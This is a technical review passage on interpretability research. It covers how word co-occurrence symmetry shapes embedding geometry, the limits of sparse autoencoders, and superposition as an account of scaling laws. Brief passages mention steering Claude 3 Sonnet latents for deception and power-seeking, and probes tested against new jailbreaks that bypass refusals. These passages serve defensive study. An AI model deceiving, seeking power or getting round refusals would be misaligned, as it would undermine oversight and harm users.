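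The network used both methods on the feature for the word "Beatles". Given this word alone, the network hardly reconstructed it. In real passages, the R² for "Beatles" and the band members' surnames was above 0.5, because related words added to the reading. In passages about the band that did not contain the word, the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles".

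Even words that the network reconstructed poorly, with an R² below 0.3, sat among related words. The network had placed them along directions they shared with their neighbours and had kept little that was specific to them. A researcher who finds a word in a sensible place on a map of features therefore cannot conclude that the model represents it accurately.

Some circles and maps come from the task rather than from correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to tell whether one American city lies north, south, east or west of another, using data in which no two cities were correlated. Its city embeddings still contained a map, because the task requires coordinates, and a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Circles in networks that perform modular addition have a similar origin.

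### A solvable theory of word embeddings

The bag-of-words experiment shows that correlations can produce a circle, but it gives no formula for the circle's size or for the shapes of other groups of words. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive these formulas for word embedding models such as word2vec. These models learn one fixed vector for each word, only from how often pairs of words occur near each other.

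Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur together within a short window of text, and P_i the overall frequency of word i. The theory uses the matrix

M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / ½(P_ij + P_iP_j).

An entry of M is zero if two words occur together as often as chance predicts and positive if they occur together more often. A small entry is close to the logarithm of P_ij/(P_iP_j), a standard measure of association. Earlier work had shown that training word2vec is approximately the same as choosing vectors whose dot products match M as closely as possible in squared error. The best vectors in m dimensions come from the m eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

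Normally one has to compute the eigenvectors numerically. For some groups of words, though, M has translation symmetry, meaning that an entry depends only on the distance between the two words' positions. January and February then have the same entry as June and July. Write C(d) for the entry of two months that are d months apart, and apply the months' part of M to a cosine wave that completes n cycles a year:

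Σ_d C(d) cos(2πn(i + d)/12) = cos(2πni/12) · Σ_d C(d) cos(2πnd/12).

The addition formula for the cosine also produces a term with a sine, but it cancels because C(d) = C(−d). The wave comes out unchanged except for a constant factor, so it is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is λₙ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πnd/12). The sine wave with the same n has the same eigenvalue. For n from 1 to 5, month i therefore has a pair of coordinates

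√(λₙ/6) · (cos(2πni/12), sin(2πni/12)).

Each pair traces a circle n times a year. These pairs are Fourier features of the month. They follow from the symmetry alone, and the form of C determines the size of each circle.

In Wikipedia, C falls roughly exponentially with the time between two months. Karkada and colleagues give the year a length of 2 and use the formula C(x) = Σₖ e^(−|x+2k|/σ), where the sum over k accounts for the same month in earlier and later years. For many evenly spaced words, the variance along harmonic n is then proportional to

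2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²).

If σ = 1, which corresponds to half a year, the first harmonic has (1 + 4π²)/(1 + π²) ≈ 3.7 times the variance of the second. The exact formula for twelve months gives about 3.5.

| Harmonic (cycles per year) | Variance relative to the first, many words | Share of total variance, twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 6% |
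| 5 | 0.04 | 5% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 2% |

A plot of the top two components therefore shows a circle. The third component, from the second harmonic, rises and falls twice a year and bends the circle into a saddle shape. Historical years do not wrap around, so their waves need not complete a whole number of cycles. With σ = 1, the first three waves go through about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles over the period, and the years form an open curve with ripples.

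The circle has a different cause in word embedding models than in the autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues. The autoencoder has to reproduce each word separately, so the circle disappears once the network has enough dimensions. A word embedding model has to reproduce the associations between words, and the circle is the correct solution even when the model has plenty of dimensions. A language model's loss matches neither of these objectives, so the theory's predictions may not hold for language models.

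### Tests in embeddings and language models

Karkada and colleagues computed M from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000. They fitted the exponential formula to the entries for months and years, then compared the shapes it predicted with word embeddings and with the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The predicted circle of months and open curve of years closely resembled the shapes in both, although the predicted overall size was usually wrong. The constants came from word counts, so the researchers could not adjust them to make the geometry fit. The simplest version of the theory assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of them are negative in Wikipedia. The proof also works under a weaker assumption, and the predicted frequencies and relative sizes of the waves still appear to be right.

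The shape changes in understandable ways where the symmetry fails. "May" is out of place among the word embeddings because it is also a verb, and the researchers left it out when computing the principal components. In Gemma, the word returned to the circle when the prompt made clear it was a month. The curve of years has kinks around the two world wars, which have a great many Wikipedia articles. Gemma also gives similar activations to years such as 1735 and 1835, because it splits numbers into single digits.

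The 48 contiguous American states are unevenly spaced, so no simple formula applies, and Karkada and colleagues computed the eigenvectors numerically. They assumed that association falls with distance and chose the constants by eye. The strongest patterns vary slowly across the map, and similar ones appeared in word embeddings, in a text embedding model and in Gemma. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the months because it rests on a qualitative resemblance.

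The theory also explains why linear probes can read dates and places from activations. A sum of slow waves can approximate a straight line, and each additional wave improves the fit. For evenly spaced words, the squared error of the best probe on the top r components has an upper bound that falls as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map. A linear probe can therefore succeed even when the representation is curved. Gurnee and colleagues found this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a linear probe for the character count reached an R² of 0.985 although the counts lie on a twisting curve.

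### Why the circle survives without month pairs

Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still place the months on a circle in the right order after information about how often months occur near each other is removed, so the circle doesn't come only from that information. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together. In the experiment, they instead edited the co-occurrence matrix, setting P_ij = P_iP_j for every pair of months, so that the months appeared to have no association with each other. The dot products of the resulting month embeddings came close to the original associations they had deleted.

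The information survived in other words. "Ski" and "beach" also have a season, and their associations with each month reveal when that month falls. Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable t, the time of year. Word i has a favourite time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g has its peak at zero and averages to zero over the year. Suppose that two words occur independently once t is known. Averaging over the year then gives

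P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u)g(u + Δ) over the year. The association depends only on the time between the two words' seasons. Translation symmetry, which the theory had to assume for the months, thus follows for all seasonal words from the fact that they share a hidden variable.

With N seasonal words, the largest eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow in proportion to N. Deleting the associations among the twelve months changes only 144 matrix entries, which hardly affects the leading eigenvectors when N is large. This robustness also depends on the embedding having far fewer dimensions than there are words, so that it cannot fit those 144 entries separately and instead fills them in from the overall pattern.

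Karkada and colleagues tested this explanation by building embeddings from small sets of words, again without the associations between months. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, and a hundred gave a very accurate reconstruction. The number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not recover the order.

### From shifts of the calendar to other symmetries

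The independent, interchangeable features of the original toy model have a much larger symmetry than the months do, because exchanging any two of them leaves all the statistics unchanged. Every off-diagonal entry of the matrix of associations is then the same, so every pattern that sums to zero has the same eigenvalue, and nothing favours a circle over any other arrangement. The statistics of the months stay nearly the same when every month moves forward by one, but exchanging January and July alters them because it changes which months are neighbours. The theory thus replaces a convenient assumption about all features with a more limited symmetry, which researchers can check in the text for each group of words.

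*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the result to other symmetries. A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the twelve shifts of the calendar. Any finite group has finitely many irreducible representations, the basic ways of writing its transformations as matrices. The paper proves that if a group's transformations leave the associations among a set of words unchanged, and exactly one transformation takes any given word to any other, then the coordinates of the embeddings are entries of these matrices, scaled by constants measured in the text. For the calendar, the entries are sines and cosines, as in the earlier result.

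The researchers first measured how well the symmetry holds for months in a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. They replaced each entry in the matrix with the average for its distance, and these averages explained 87% of the variation. The predicted positions of the months had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the actual embeddings, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the labels.

They also tested the theory on music, which has a different symmetry group. In 371 Bach chorales, they counted how often each of the 24 major and minor chords occurs near each other chord. The group consists of transpositions, which move every chord by the same interval, and inversions, which swap major and minor chords and reverse the direction of movement. A matrix with this symmetry has only 19 distinct values, yet it explained 82% of the variation in the measured matrix, far more than any of 2,000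 random relabellings of the chords. The theory predicts interleaved circles of major and minor chords. The strongest pair of components follows the circle of fifths, and the predicted positions had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the embeddings.

The paper's third case is less conclusive. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found earlier in 2026 that language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches the sky. If association depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere. Storan and colleagues found these harmonics in order of increasing frequency in five of seven models. But they could not count words in the models' training data, so they used the similarities between activations instead. Similarities that depend only on angle yield spherical harmonics no matter what produced the similarities,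 so this test shows that the activations have the symmetry but not that it came from text.

For evidence from text, they examined 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which association followed position in the sky. Embeddings from these books matched the celestial sphere with a cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. Selecting the books this way somewhat favours the theory, though a simulation suggested that a perfect symmetry would produce a similar match in a sample this small.

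Storan and colleagues note that many groups of words will not have such a symmetry. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the approach to hierarchies, such as the relation between a word and its more general category. It also cites a derivation of the "king" minus "man" plus "woman" pattern from discrete attributes, such as gender.

### What word pairs leave unexplained

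Pairwise statistics can predict where words lie relative to each other, but not how later layers use those positions. For example, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B does not add six months to August by rotating halfway round its circle of months. It adds six and eight to get 14, using the same base-10 mechanism as for other sums, and then converts 14 to February. This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which showed that later layers can read the starting month from the circle but did not establish that the addition takes place there.

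It is also unclear whether the space between two words on a circle means anything. Engels and colleagues saw signs that it does. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" did. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced this kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B but found it small. Clock times moved a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction that did encode time of day, outside the circle's plane, shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

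Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation steadily around the circle at layer 2 and measured the effect at layer 28. The effect was small near each day and large in between, as if the model had seven separate states. Part of this pattern came from the output scores for the weekday names, but researchers do not fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others. The finding is consistent with the co-occurrence theory, which predicts the positions of the seven weekday names but does not require the points between them to represent anything.

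A word embedding is fixed, but a language model uses context to change its representation of a word from layer to layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) criticizes the co-occurrence accounts on these grounds and instead studies the average effect of attention at each layer. It finds that this average correlates strongly with co-occurrence statistics, which may help explain why predictions from word embeddings hold in language models.

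The theory applies even less directly to the character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their curve has the same ripples that Karkada and colleagues derive for representations of calendar years, but a character count is not a word, so it has no co-occurrence statistics of its own in the text. The model has to compute it by adding up the lengths of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that many attention heads each contribute part of the curve, because no single head's output varies enough to produce all of it. Other heads then compare the count with the line width, which has its own curve. Their query and key matrices rotate one curve relative to the other so that the dot product is large when a certain number of characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of that number.

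## Sparse autoencoders and the assumptions they took from the toy model

Researchers have to infer a language model's features from its activations. If each activation is a sum of a few feature directions, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy model, researchers may be able to recover those directions by searching for a set from which every activation can be rebuilt using only a few at a time. This search is called dictionary learning, and Barez and colleagues trace it to decades of work on sparse coding unrelated to language models.

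Part of the theory is encouraging. If the directions are known, a single linear map that reads back every combination of k active features needs a width that grows nearly as k², according to Shi and colleagues. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation can succeed with a width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor. In a language model, though, both the directions and the active features are unknown.

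### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with one pass through a small network. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the following version. For an activation h,

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

The first line is the encoder. It computes a strength fᵢ for each entry of a long list, and these entries are called latents, to keep them apart from the features that the language model itself uses. The second line is the decoder, which adds up one direction dᵢ per latent. Training adjusts eᵢ, dᵢ and the biases b and c to minimize the average of

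‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes total activity, which pushes most latents to zero. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could shrink the penalty by making fᵢ small and dᵢ long. Later versions enforce sparsity differently. TopK keeps only the k strongest latents for each activation, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, and JumpReLU sets every latent below a learned threshold to zero.

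The method takes over several assumptions from the toy model:

| Assumption | Where it enters | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Features add linearly | The decoder is a weighted sum | The rest ends up as reconstruction error |
| Each feature has one dimension | Each latent has one strength and one direction | Several latents divide up a circle or curve, such as the months |
| Features are sparse | The penalty on activity | A feature that is active on most inputs is expensive to represent |
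| Features lie in one layer | Training uses activations from a single point in the model | The dictionary holds only part of a feature spread over several layers |
| Features are identifiable | Researchers treat a dictionary with a low loss as the model's own | Other dictionaries fit just as well |

Researchers can partly work around the fourth assumption with crosscoders, which take activations from several layers at once. The last assumption has caused most of the problems, and it does not appear in the formulas.

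### Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's interpretability team first tried sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized production model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 2% of latents in the smallest autoencoder, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest therefore had about 12 million working latents.

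Some latents were very specific. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. Others responded to sarcasm, errors in code or deception. Rarer concepts got their own latents only in larger dictionaries. The researchers also steered the model by changing latents for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and bias, and its outputs changed in ways that fit the interpretations of those latents.

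Templeton and colleagues wrote that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to judge whether the features faithfully captured the model's computations. They used the training loss as a proxy for quality because dictionaries with a low loss tended to look interpretable. Steering shows that a direction affects the output, but the model may not use that direction as a distinct unit in its computations.

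### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong latents

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked what the best possible autoencoder would find if activations followed the toy model exactly. The activations are h = Wx, as before, with the columns of W in opposite pairs or polygons. To get a closed-form solution, they dropped the biases and the activity penalty and used the same matrix for encoding and decoding. With these simplifications, they derived that the columns of W, which are the true directions, are an optimal dictionary.

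The latents can still have the wrong strengths. Suppose three features share two dimensions, with the first in its own dimension and the other two pointing in opposite directions along the second. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature is the strongest but appears weaker than the first, and the third appears absent. The reconstruction is still perfect, so training does not correct these strengths. If the three features are instead 120 degrees apart, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, only the first latent is active, at 0.3.

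No other method could do better in the first example, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce exactly the same activation. The layer has lost the information, so the model's later layers cannot recover it either. The example rules out reading latents as the true list of features whenever several are active together.

If the features are so sparse that only one is ever active, the interference disappears and this dictionary gives the right strengths. Cui and colleagues also state that it is then the only optimal dictionary, up to reordering. But it may not be the only one if the latents use ReLU and have no sparsity penalty. For example, four features can form two opposite pairs along the axes of a plane. Rotating the dictionary by 45 degrees still reconstructs every activation exactly, but each latent now responds to two features. Allowing only one active latent would rule out the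 rotated dictionary. Sparse data therefore do not guarantee a unique optimal dictionary without a sparsity constraint on the latents.

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) treat this lack of uniqueness as the central problem. They too assume that features are almost always active alone. Their loss, which again has no penalty, is then zero whenever the autoencoder reconstructs each feature's direction correctly. When there are more latents than features, many dictionaries do this, including some that contain none of the true directions.

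Training can also stop at a solution that is not optimal. In the smallest example from Tang and colleagues, two features have perpendicular directions. One latent responds to both features and outputs the average of their directions, and a second latent is dead. Every gradient is zero, so training stops at a loss of 1 even though 0 is possible. They prove that such points are common, but their definition requires only that neither the encoder nor the decoder can improve while the other stays fixed. Some of these points may therefore be easy to escape by changing both at once. Reinitializing dead latents is a common remedy, and it lowered the final loss of an autoencoder that Tang and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B.

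### Splitting and absorption

Concepts in text form hierarchies. For example, every passage about a border collie is also about a dog. Suppose a model represents "dog" with a unit vector d, and whatever is specific to border collies with a perpendicular unit vector c. A passage about some other dog produces the activation d, and a passage about a border collie produces d + c.

A dictionary with the two true directions needs both latents for the collie passage, each at a strength of 1, so the activity penalty is 2λ. Replacing the c latent with a unit-length latent along d + c lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ, because the new latent reconstructs the passage alone with a strength of √2. Nothing changes for other dogs. The encoder can keep the "dog" latent off for collies by computing it as the input's dot product with d − c, which is 1 for other dogs and 0 for collies.

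The collie latent has absorbed part of the dog feature. A researcher who looks at the "dog" latent's strongest examples would see only dogs and label it "dog", but anyone using it to detect dogs would miss every collie. Splitting can remove the "dog" latent entirely if the dictionary has room for a latent for every breed, so a larger dictionary may lack a concept that a smaller one had.

Tang and colleagues explain absorption as a point where training gets stuck. In the collie example, though, the absorbed dictionary has a lower loss than the true one, so better optimization would not help and the objective has to change. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, appear to reduce absorption considerably.

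### Comparison with nearly random directions

Researchers don't have a list of a language model's true features, so they usually judge autoencoders by indirect scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether those scores depend on having learned the right directions. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with three constrained versions. The first kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting value. The second froze the decoder at random directions drawn to match the spread of real activations. The third froze the encoder's directions at random values.

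The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents, about 160 active at a time, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best latent detects a concept such as positive sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test swaps latents between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo" to change the country the model names without changing the language it associates with the city. Its score averages success at changing the target attribute and success at preserving the others.

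| Version | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also measured interpretability by having one language model describe a latent and another use the description to predict which passages activate it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained version and 88% for the version whose decoder stayed near its initial values.

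Korznikov and colleagues say the handicapped versions "match" trained ones, which is a little too strong. Across all layers and models, training gave significantly better reconstruction in 30 of 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20. The editing score is also of little use outside the layer in the table, because at layer 19 and in Llama-3-8B every version scored close to 0.5, roughly what an edit with no effect would get.

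A cosine limit of 0.8 also leaves more freedom than it seems to. A direction can turn by 37 degrees, which in 2,304 dimensions is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any chosen feature, whereas two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder, which determines which passages activate a latent, was also free to learn in this version. A tighter limit of 0.95 is therefore more informative. It reduced the variance explained to 0.69, but probing accuracy fell only to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself. A high score on these tests is weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own features.

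### Comparison with simple probes

Another way to judge a dictionary is to compare it with other methods on the same task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose probing, training a small classifier to detect a property of a text from a model's activations. If latents correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should need fewer training examples and be less affected by misleading data.

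They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, and used activations from Gemma-2-9B, with a replication on Llama-3.1-8B. Their autoencoder probes picked the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on test data. They did this once with the autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without.

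Adding the autoencoder probes slightly lowered the average result with ample, balanced data and brought no meaningful gain with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. Logistic regression also did better on average in direct comparisons with wrong training labels and with test data that differed from the training data. One failure clearly occurred because a latent for the phrase "living room" did not respond to the French phrase. The latent ranked a positive example above a negative one 99% of the time in English but only 64% of the time after translation into French.

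Autoencoders had looked better in earlier work by Anthropic, which took each latent's maximum over all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which the autoencoder probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the competing probes could also combine information from several tokens. In *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that throughout the project, promising results disappeared whenever they found a stronger baseline. One exception came from a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, many of them mislabelled, where a single latent did better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences.

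Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a task closer to safety. In a March 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to recognize harmful requests and tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Linear probes on the raw activations were almost perfect, even on the new data. Probes on a single autoencoder latent could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse on the new data, and training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team gave autoencoder research a lower priority as a result. It still found autoencoders useful for exploring data, since the latents had exposed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts that a probe could have exploited.

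The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that these experiments do not test whether an autoencoder decomposes activations well. Even a perfect dictionary might not help, because a probe restricted to a few concepts won't necessarily generalize better than one that can use everything. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people inspect the latents and remove those that should be irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to this on three tasks, using a language model to rank the latents by relevance. Removing the less relevant ones helped on two tasks, but the gains were much smaller than the losses from the change in data.

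Marks's objection applies less well to another DeepMind result. Smith and colleagues trained ordinary linear probes, with no limit on the number of latents, on the autoencoder's reconstructions. These probes also did significantly worse on new data than probes on the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent.

Other participants in the same discussion defended a more modest use of autoencoders. They compared autoencoders to clustering, which can suggest hypotheses about unfamiliar data without revealing its true categories. This defence gives up the assumption that the dictionary contains the features the model itself uses. One commenter added that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one in the benchmarks, in which case a latent that accurately captured the model's concept would score worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's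 labels.

### Synthetic features as a test

Toy models remain useful for testing sparse autoencoders because their features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and sparsity. When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions, counting a cosine above 0.8 as a match. TopK found 99.9%, so the task was solvable. When the frequencies varied widely, as they do in language models, TopK found 43%. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent features.

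The same designs rank differently on another synthetic test. Tang and colleagues used 16,000 latents and a far less crowded set of 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. BatchTopK found 84.8% of the features and TopK found 84.9%, even though a match required a cosine similarity of 0.95. JumpReLU found none. Recovery rates therefore depend on the density of features as well as the autoencoder, and nobody knows which density is right for a language model.

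Both tests draw their features independently, so they leave out the conditions that cause absorption. Merging "dog" and "collie" into one latent improves sparsity because collies never appear without dogs. Two independent rare features almost never appear together, so merging them would barely improve it. An autoencoder can therefore recover independent features perfectly and still absorb hierarchical ones. Independent random directions also lack the clusters and circles that correlated text produces. TopK's large advantage on synthetic data did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where its handicapped versions again scored close to the trained one.

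Some newer benchmarks add correlations. On SynthSAEBench, one of these, when 20 latents could be active, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.32 for BatchTopK. With 100, it was 0.83 and 0.49. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest testing probes on models trained to play board games. The board position provides labels such as "there is a knight on f3", and the activations come from a trained network instead of a random generator. But the network may not represent the position in terms of these labels.

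## Feature overlap as an explanation of scaling laws

Larger language models have lower loss, and the improvement is regular enough to extrapolate. Engineers describe it with scaling laws, formulas such as L = C/N^k + L₀, where N is the number of parameters and L₀ is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model. The exponent k sets how fast the loss approaches L₀. These formulas are fitted to measurements, and researchers disagree about why they work.

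In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose that interference between features partly explains neural scaling laws. Their theory predicts the scaling exponent for model width, so researchers can test it without a complete list of the model's features, which sparse autoencoders have not reliably provided.

### Two regimes in the autoencoder

Liu and colleagues kept the ReLU autoencoder but gave its n features unequal frequencies. Feature i is active with probability pᵢ ∝ 1/i^α, so a larger α concentrates the activity in fewer features. An active feature has a strength between 0 and 2, and one feature per input is active on average. They used weight decay to control superposition separately from the data. Strong weight decay shrinks the directions Wᵢ until the network represents only about m features. Negative weight decay pushes every Wᵢ towards length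 one, so the network represents all n.

Suppose first that the network stores the m most frequent features perfectly and outputs zero for the rest. An active feature's squared strength averages 4/3, so the loss is

L = (4/3) Σ_{i>m} pᵢ ∝ ∫ₘⁿ i^(−α) di = (m^(1−α) − n^(1−α)) / (α − 1).

If α is above 1 and n is much larger than m, the second term is negligible and the loss falls as m^(−(α−1)). The loss follows a power law here only because the frequencies do. When the frequencies fell exponentially, the measured loss did not follow a power law.

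If the network stores all the features, the loss comes from their overlaps. There is a lower limit on how small these can be. For n unit vectors, the matrix WᵀW has n ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to n, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when all m are equal to n/m, which gives n²/m. This is also the sum of all the squared dot products, including the n products of a vector with itself. Subtracting those and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining products gives

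average of (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1)),

which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√m. A negative bias of similar size removes most of the interference, but it also makes the readings of active features too low by a similar amount. Squaring errors of this size gives a loss proportional to 1/m, whatever the exact frequencies. This is an argument about orders of magnitude, since Liu and colleagues did not solve for the best weights.

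The argument fails when the frequencies are very unequal. Vectors can all have the minimum overlap only if there are at most m(m + 1)/2 of them. In the trained networks, roughly the m²/2 most frequent features had small overlaps, and the others were crowded together. If the crowded features' errors do not shrink with width, replacing m with m²/2 in the first calculation gives a loss that falls as m^(−2(α−1)). The measured width exponents α_m followed the rule

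α_m ≈ max{1, 2(α − 1)}.

Liu and colleagues observed this rule but did not derive it. It is somewhat surprising, because a sum of two power laws normally follows the slower one as m grows, whereas under this rule the loss follows the faster one. They suggest that training shifts the error towards whichever group of features lets the loss fall faster.

| α | Exponent if only the top m are stored | Loss after doubling the width | Exponent if all are stored | Loss after doubling the width |
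|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 87% | 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 71% | 1 | 50% |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 57% | 1.6 | 33% |

In larger networks, with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, the fitted exponents under strong superposition were 1.01 when feature frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 when they followed a power law with α = 1.2, and 0.89 when they fell linearly.

### Four families of language models

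To apply the theory to language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, represented by its vector in the output (unembedding) matrix. They concluded that the models are in strong superposition because the vocabularies are much larger than the models' widths and no token's vector had length zero. The frequency of the i-th most common token fell roughly as 1/i, so α is near 1 and the rule predicts a width exponent of 1.

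They examined OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between token directions was roughly 1/m, although the data were noisy and they did not fit a line. They then measured each model's loss on four text datasets and fitted

L = C/m^α_m + constant,

with the same C and α_m throughout and a separate constant for each combination of model family and dataset. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. They also inferred an exponent from DeepMind's Chinchilla models, a set trained to measure scaling laws. There the number of parameters grows as m^2.52 and the loss falls with an exponent of 0.35 in the number of parameters, which gives 0.88 ± 0.06 for width.

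With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width reduces the width-dependent part of the loss to about 53% of its previous value, compared with 50% for an exponent of exactly 1. If the total loss were 3.0 and the width-dependent part were 0.6, doubling the width would reduce the total to about 2.72. Chinchilla models with twice the width have about 5.7 times as many parameters.

Language models minimize a different loss from the autoencoder's squared error, but Liu and colleagues argue that this changes little. If the final activation points exactly along the correct token's vector, one can expand the loss in powers of its small overlaps with the other tokens' vectors. They attribute the first-order term to correlations in language, which do not depend on the model's width m. The second-order term contains the squared overlaps, so it falls as 1/m. This assumes that the token vectors stay about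 the same length as models get wider, which Liu and colleagues checked.

### How much the match proves

The overlap measurement is weaker evidence than it seems, because an output matrix with random directions would give the same result as one arranged by training. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in m dimensions sum to one, so each averages 1/m, and so does the vector's squared dot product with any fixed unit vector. To address this, Liu and colleagues measured how much the overlaps vary in their autoencoders. Among features with similar frequencies, the overlaps varied less in size than they would among random vectors, which suggests that training had spread the directions out. They did not report this comparison for language models. Random directions would not refute their theory, which requires only overlaps of about 1/√m, whether learned or not. But the measurement then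 shows little more than that the token directions are not strongly crowded together.

Tokens are also a questionable choice of features. Liu and colleagues call this choice a "simple mapping" and acknowledge that the layers between input and output also contribute to the loss. Shi and colleagues object that the analysis measures only the output matrix, not the intermediate layers, so it does not identify what causes scaling in the whole network. The autoencoder's features are also independent, unlike words in text. In the autoencoder trained on Wikipedia, interference from related words often improved the reconstruction, so greater overlap does not always increase the error.

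The wider models in these families also usually have more layers, so a fit with width as its only variable attributes some of the effect of depth to width. Liu and colleagues reply that the loss is roughly a function of width plus a function of depth. For a given number of parameters, the best shape balances the two terms, so if developers choose shapes close to the best one, both terms should shrink at similar rates. An exponent near 1 is therefore compatible with their theory, but they did not know the function of depth and could not rule out that the depth term produced the exponent.

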